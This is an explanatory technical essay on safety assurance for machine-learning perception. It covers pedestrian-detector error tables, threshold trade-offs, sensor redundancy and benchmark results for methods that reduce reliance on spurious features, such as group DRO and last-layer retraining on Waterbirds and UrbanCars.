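Defining the missed pedestrian on the dark street by its output error suggests adding a second sensor. Defining it by its input condition suggests training on more night images, and defining it by its internal cause suggests training the detector to rely less on visible legs.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides mitigations by when they act. Design-time measures are applied before the system goes into use and make errors rarer. Operation-time measures keep the remaining errors from causing harm.

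### Trading misses for false alarms

A detector gives each candidate object a score and reports the ones above a threshold. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities and missing a pedestrian is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If a candidate has probability *p* of being a pedestrian, not reporting it has an expected harm of 9*p*, and reporting it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Reporting does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would be much too high.

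A team can also build this difference into training, which normally doesn't account for how dangerous an error is. Abrecht and colleagues describe doing this by giving dangerous cases larger weights in the training objective or by including more of them in the training data.

False alarms are often easier to catch afterwards than misses. A plausibility check can reject a "pedestrian" who seems to have moved 20 metres in a tenth of a second, but it has nothing to check when the detector misses someone. Burton therefore suggests that a team may accept extra false alarms in return for fewer misses. Suppose a lower threshold cuts a detector's misses from 100 to 60 per 1,000 pedestrians but raises its false alarms from 50 to 400. A plausibility check then removes 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 2% of the 940 correct detections, leaving 79 misses and 40 false alarms, both fewer than at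 the start.

The engineer can do all this without knowing why the detector fails. But lowering the threshold doesn't help when the network gives a pedestrian a score near zero.

### More data, monitors and limits on use

For a row defined by an input condition, the usual first step is to add training images that show the condition. If it is too rare or varied for that, a run-time monitor can compare each new image with the training data and warn when they differ greatly. This monitor can also react to conditions that nobody listed. Monitors that rely on the network's confidence are weaker because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, confidence becomes less accurate on images unlike the training data, and the car most needs a warning on those images.

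The team can also restrict the operating domain or, as Burton suggests, lower the car's speed in certain weather. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 30 km/h needs only 36% of the distance it needs at 50 km/h. At the lower speed, the car may still stop in time even if the detector finds a pedestrian late. Banning night driving removes every miss at night, but it leaves the daytime misses and makes the car much less useful.

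### Burton's table for a pedestrian detector

Burton applies an analysis similar to FMEA to a pedestrian detector. This version of the table leaves out the metrics columns and simplifies some of the wording.

| Output error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | None |
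| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling | None |
| Miss | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
| Miss | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with another sensor |
| False alarm | Reliance on a spurious feature | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Plausibility checks |
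| False alarm | Lack of generalisation | Change in the inputs after training | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Each output error appears twice, with different mitigations each time. Adversarial training trains the network on images with small changes designed to mislead it. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a given size can alter the output for a particular image. Neither would help much with a detector that misses wheelchair users because its training data included very few of them.

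Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If a network gives "pedestrian" a score of 4 and "cyclist" a score of 0, the probability of "pedestrian" is 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers it to 88%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so it can't correct a wrong classification. It only makes the network's confidence match its accuracy more closely, so that the rest of the system can disregard doubtful answers.

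The cause alone doesn't determine the mitigation either. The first and fourth rows have the same insufficiency, cause and design-time measure, but only the miss has an operation-time measure. A second sensor can detect an object that the camera missed, but it helps less when the camera has found the object and misclassified it.

Burton calls the insufficiencies failure modes, so the table is a list of internal causes. It is still useful, mainly because it has a separate column for the output error.

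### Why one row may need several remedies

Errors with the same output can need different remedies, so Abrecht and colleagues want engineers to start from the source of an error. Suppose a detector misses two stop signs, one because of a misleading patch beside it and the other because its new design was not in the training data. Adversarial training may help with the first sign, but it uses altered versions of signs already in the data, so it doesn't teach the network the new design. New training images would help with the second sign but leave the detector vulnerable to the patch.

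A list of output errors puts all missed stop signs in the same row, whether or not a patch caused the miss. If patches cause 10 of every 100 misses, a perfect defence against them still leaves 90, but an engineer can't predict that from the row.

The wrong remedy can also do damage. Abrecht and colleagues mention that adversarial training can lower performance on ordinary images or make a network less robust to other kinds of corruption.

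They are less worried about overlap between causes, because a mitigation that works for the overlap addresses every cause in it. For example, a program that monitors input data can detect changes caused by either a new camera or a new kind of vehicle on the roads. They still list these as separate concerns because the team can control which camera it installs but not what other people drive.

### A second sensor against causes that nobody listed

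Redundancy is the strongest reply to this argument. If radar detects a person the camera's network missed, the car can brake whether the cause was darkness, hidden legs or something no engineer has thought of. Burton suggests using radar data this way, to find places in an image where the network may have missed an object. Radar may also detect some pedestrians too heavily hidden for any network to recognise in a camera image.

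The answer depends on how often both sensors fail together. Suppose that in 2% of encounters a pedestrian is standing behind a van, and that the camera misses 90% of these pedestrians and the radar misses 80%. In all other encounters, the camera misses 3% and the radar misses 8%. Within each situation, the two sensors fail independently.

| | Behind a van | Elsewhere | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
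| Share of encounters | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Camera misses | 90% | 3% | 4.7% |
| Radar misses | 80% | 8% | 9.4% |
| Both miss | 72% | 0.24% | 1.7% |

The radar detects 91% of all pedestrians but only 65% of the ones the camera has missed. As a result, the share of pedestrians missed by both sensors is almost four times the 0.45% an engineer would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates. Of these joint misses, 86% happen behind vans.

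Shared data can have the same effect as a shared obstruction. Abrecht and colleagues point out that data from different sensors often cover the same distribution of scenes, even though the readings look very different. If a team records camera and radar data on the same drives and encounters hardly any wheelchair users, both networks will be trained on few examples of them.

A second sensor therefore protects against many unlisted causes but not against unlisted conditions that affect both sensors. The engineer still has to analyze input conditions, by testing both sensors on the same encounters and looking for conditions in which they fail together. The car also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports a person, it will brake for the false alarms of both.

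### Training for the worst group

Researchers have compared some of the design-time measures directly, mostly on image classifiers with a known shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the test that later studies use most often. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to distinguish land birds from water birds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images.

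| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water bird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each of the four groups combines a correct class with an input condition. A typical failure, calling a water bird on land a land bird, is an output error under an input condition, so it uses two of the three definitions. The researchers divided the images by background because they already suspected that networks would rely on it, so the third definition, by internal cause, is also involved.

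Standard training minimises the average loss, where the loss ℓᵢ measures how wrong the network with weights θ is on image *i*:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group *g* is currently doing worst:

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ(θ)

Suppose one network gets 1% of the 4,555 matching images wrong and 40% of the 240 others, and a second network gets 4% wrong in every group. If the loss is the error rate, the first network has the lower average loss, at 3% compared with 4%, but the second has the lower worst-group loss, at 4% compared with 40%.

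The training procedure gives each group a weight, so that groups on which the network keeps failing gradually come to dominate training. At each step it picks a group at random, takes an image from it, raises the group's weight according to the loss on that image, and adjusts the network in proportion to the weight. With four equal weights, a loss of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the chosen group's weight rises from 25% to about 29%.

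This was not enough on its own, because a large network can memorise 56 images. Once it gets every training image right, no group has any loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

| Worst-group accuracy on new images | Ordinary penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 21.3% |
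| Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% |

An engineer who tried the strong penalty alone would have rejected it, so the two fixes have to be tested together. The model was still less accurate on new images than on training images for small groups, so the researchers also added a term to each group's loss, *C*/√*n_g*, where *n_g* is the number of training images in the group. With *C* = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

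### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a network that relies on backgrounds has also learned to recognise the birds, by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. When the training data contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight.

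That diagnosis suggests retraining only the classifier's last layer, which takes little compute. The last layer combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last one with a new one trained on separate images, with equal numbers from each group. They did this ten times with different random selections of images and averaged the resulting weights.

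| Method | Study | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sampling the groups equally | Sagawa and colleagues | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Standard training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 94.2% | 92.9% |

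The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. On 1,000 images with that mix, group DRO makes 65 errors and standard training makes 30. Group DRO is still preferable if errors on the rare group are much more serious than other errors, or if the rare group will be more common in use than in training. A worksheet with a single row for "wrong class" would show only that the overall error rate had roughly doubled, not how it had changed for each group.

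Sampling the groups equally, which resembles adding more images of the rare condition, achieves most of the gain on Waterbirds, but it isn't reliable. On a language task in which negation words were the spurious feature, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

The 1.5-point difference between last-layer retraining and group DRO is weak evidence that either method is better, because the two studies' results for standard training differ by 11 points.

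Last-layer retraining can work only if the earlier layers have encoded the right feature, much as stronger attention helped vision-language models mainly when they had already encoded the evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found a case where this condition failed. They trained a network on images with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit always matched the correct answer. A new last layer could not recover the vehicle well from this network. In such cases, an engineer has to change the data or retrain the whole network.

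A successful repair is also weak evidence about the cause. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that retraining the last layer can improve worst-group accuracy even when the images used for retraining have the same kind of imbalance as the training set. The paper tested one explanation for this, but the experiments did not support it. If retraining works without balanced data, an improvement doesn't prove that balancing the groups caused it.

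*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reported 97% accuracy for the worst group on Waterbirds. But the dataset has only one planted shortcut, and everyone who uses it knows what the shortcut is.

### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when a classifier can rely on two unreliable cues. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, shows a car against a background with another object beside it. The classifier must label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images.

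The next table gives accuracy on test images with the same mix as the training data, followed by the change in percentage points when one or both cues mislead.

| Method | Cues labelled | Usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
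| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

When the groups accounted only for the background, group DRO made the classifier much less dependent on it but more than twice as dependent on the object. With object labels alone, the reverse happened. Last-layer retraining had a milder version of the same side effect. This is probably because training favors the next easiest feature once the first stops helping. *MiMu* (2025) also found signs that shortcuts compete, since adding a watermark as a second cue made models rely less on the background.

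Even with only one cue labelled, the partial fixes improved the classifier's results on images where both cues were misleading. But a team that tested only the shortcut it had listed would report success and miss the new weakness.

Some methods try to avoid labels by briefly training a first network and treating the images it misclassifies as those that lack the shortcut. One of them, Just Train Twice, made the classifier more dependent on the object when the first network was trained for one pass through the data, and more dependent on the background when it was trained for two. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the first network learned the shortcuts. It relied mostly on the background after one pass and had shifted towards the object by the second, so its errors reflected a different shortcut each time.

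They also looked for the effect in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures, meant to correct a different shortcut, increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 percentage points. This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. The carton class has only 50 test images, so the increase amounts to three images, and over all classes the drop in accuracy from the watermark grew by just half a point.

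Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, using images in which they have altered that cue. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but the team has to know which shortcuts exist, and the method doesn't mitigate any they have missed.

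### Which results hold in 2025 and 2026

In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), standard training still reached only 64.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, and 46.4% when the training data had no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Fel and colleagues reached at least 93% in this harder case by penalizing reliance on the background.

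It is less certain which repairs work best. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repair methods under conditions closer to a hospital with little data. Most of the datasets had 800 training images and 200 for choosing settings, and the spurious feature matched the correct class in up to 98% of cases. At 98%, the rarest groups had eight training images and two for choosing settings. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining.

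The older methods struggled because there were so few images. If two groups have eight training images each, a balanced set drawn from the training data can contain at most 32 images. Two images from a group are also far too few for choosing between versions of a network. A version that is right on 70% of a group has a 49% chance of getting both images right, which would make it look perfect.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. A generator changes each image just enough to flip the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. For example, if darkening a watermark changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the network is trained on the edited image with the label "not smiling". The method can create examples of a group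 that is entirely missing from the data. Its drawback is that, in practice, an expert would have to judge many images. Researchers can use an unbiased model as the teacher in experiments, but a team that already had such a model would have little need to repair the network.

Delzer and Bender also tested the methods that need group labels using labels from an automatic tool. The tool had trouble with complex features and very small groups, so a team may know that a shortcut exists and still be unable to mark the images the remedy needs.

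These experiments used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but takes the results for competing methods from their original papers where possible. Given the 11-point difference between two studies' results for standard training, small leads in such comparisons are weak evidence that one method is better.

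Larger models that combine images and text have the same kind of weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (June 2025) tested 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on the misleading cue. Extra training on artificial examples also helped with patterns not included in those examples, which is more hopeful than the UrbanCars result. But the training lowered the models' overall performance, the same trade-off as in Waterbirds. Models released since the study may behave differently.

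An engineer can find a misleading cue without learning how to remove it. *SpurLens* (2025) automatically identifies cues that affect multimodal models but offers neither a root cause nor a reliable mitigation. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that the errors in one discovered slice may come from a single shortcut, from several, or from a lack of usable evidence in the image. Group DRO with one label suits the first case but could make the second worse. In the third, retraining can't supply information the camera didn't record, so a second sensor may be the only one of these measures that helps.
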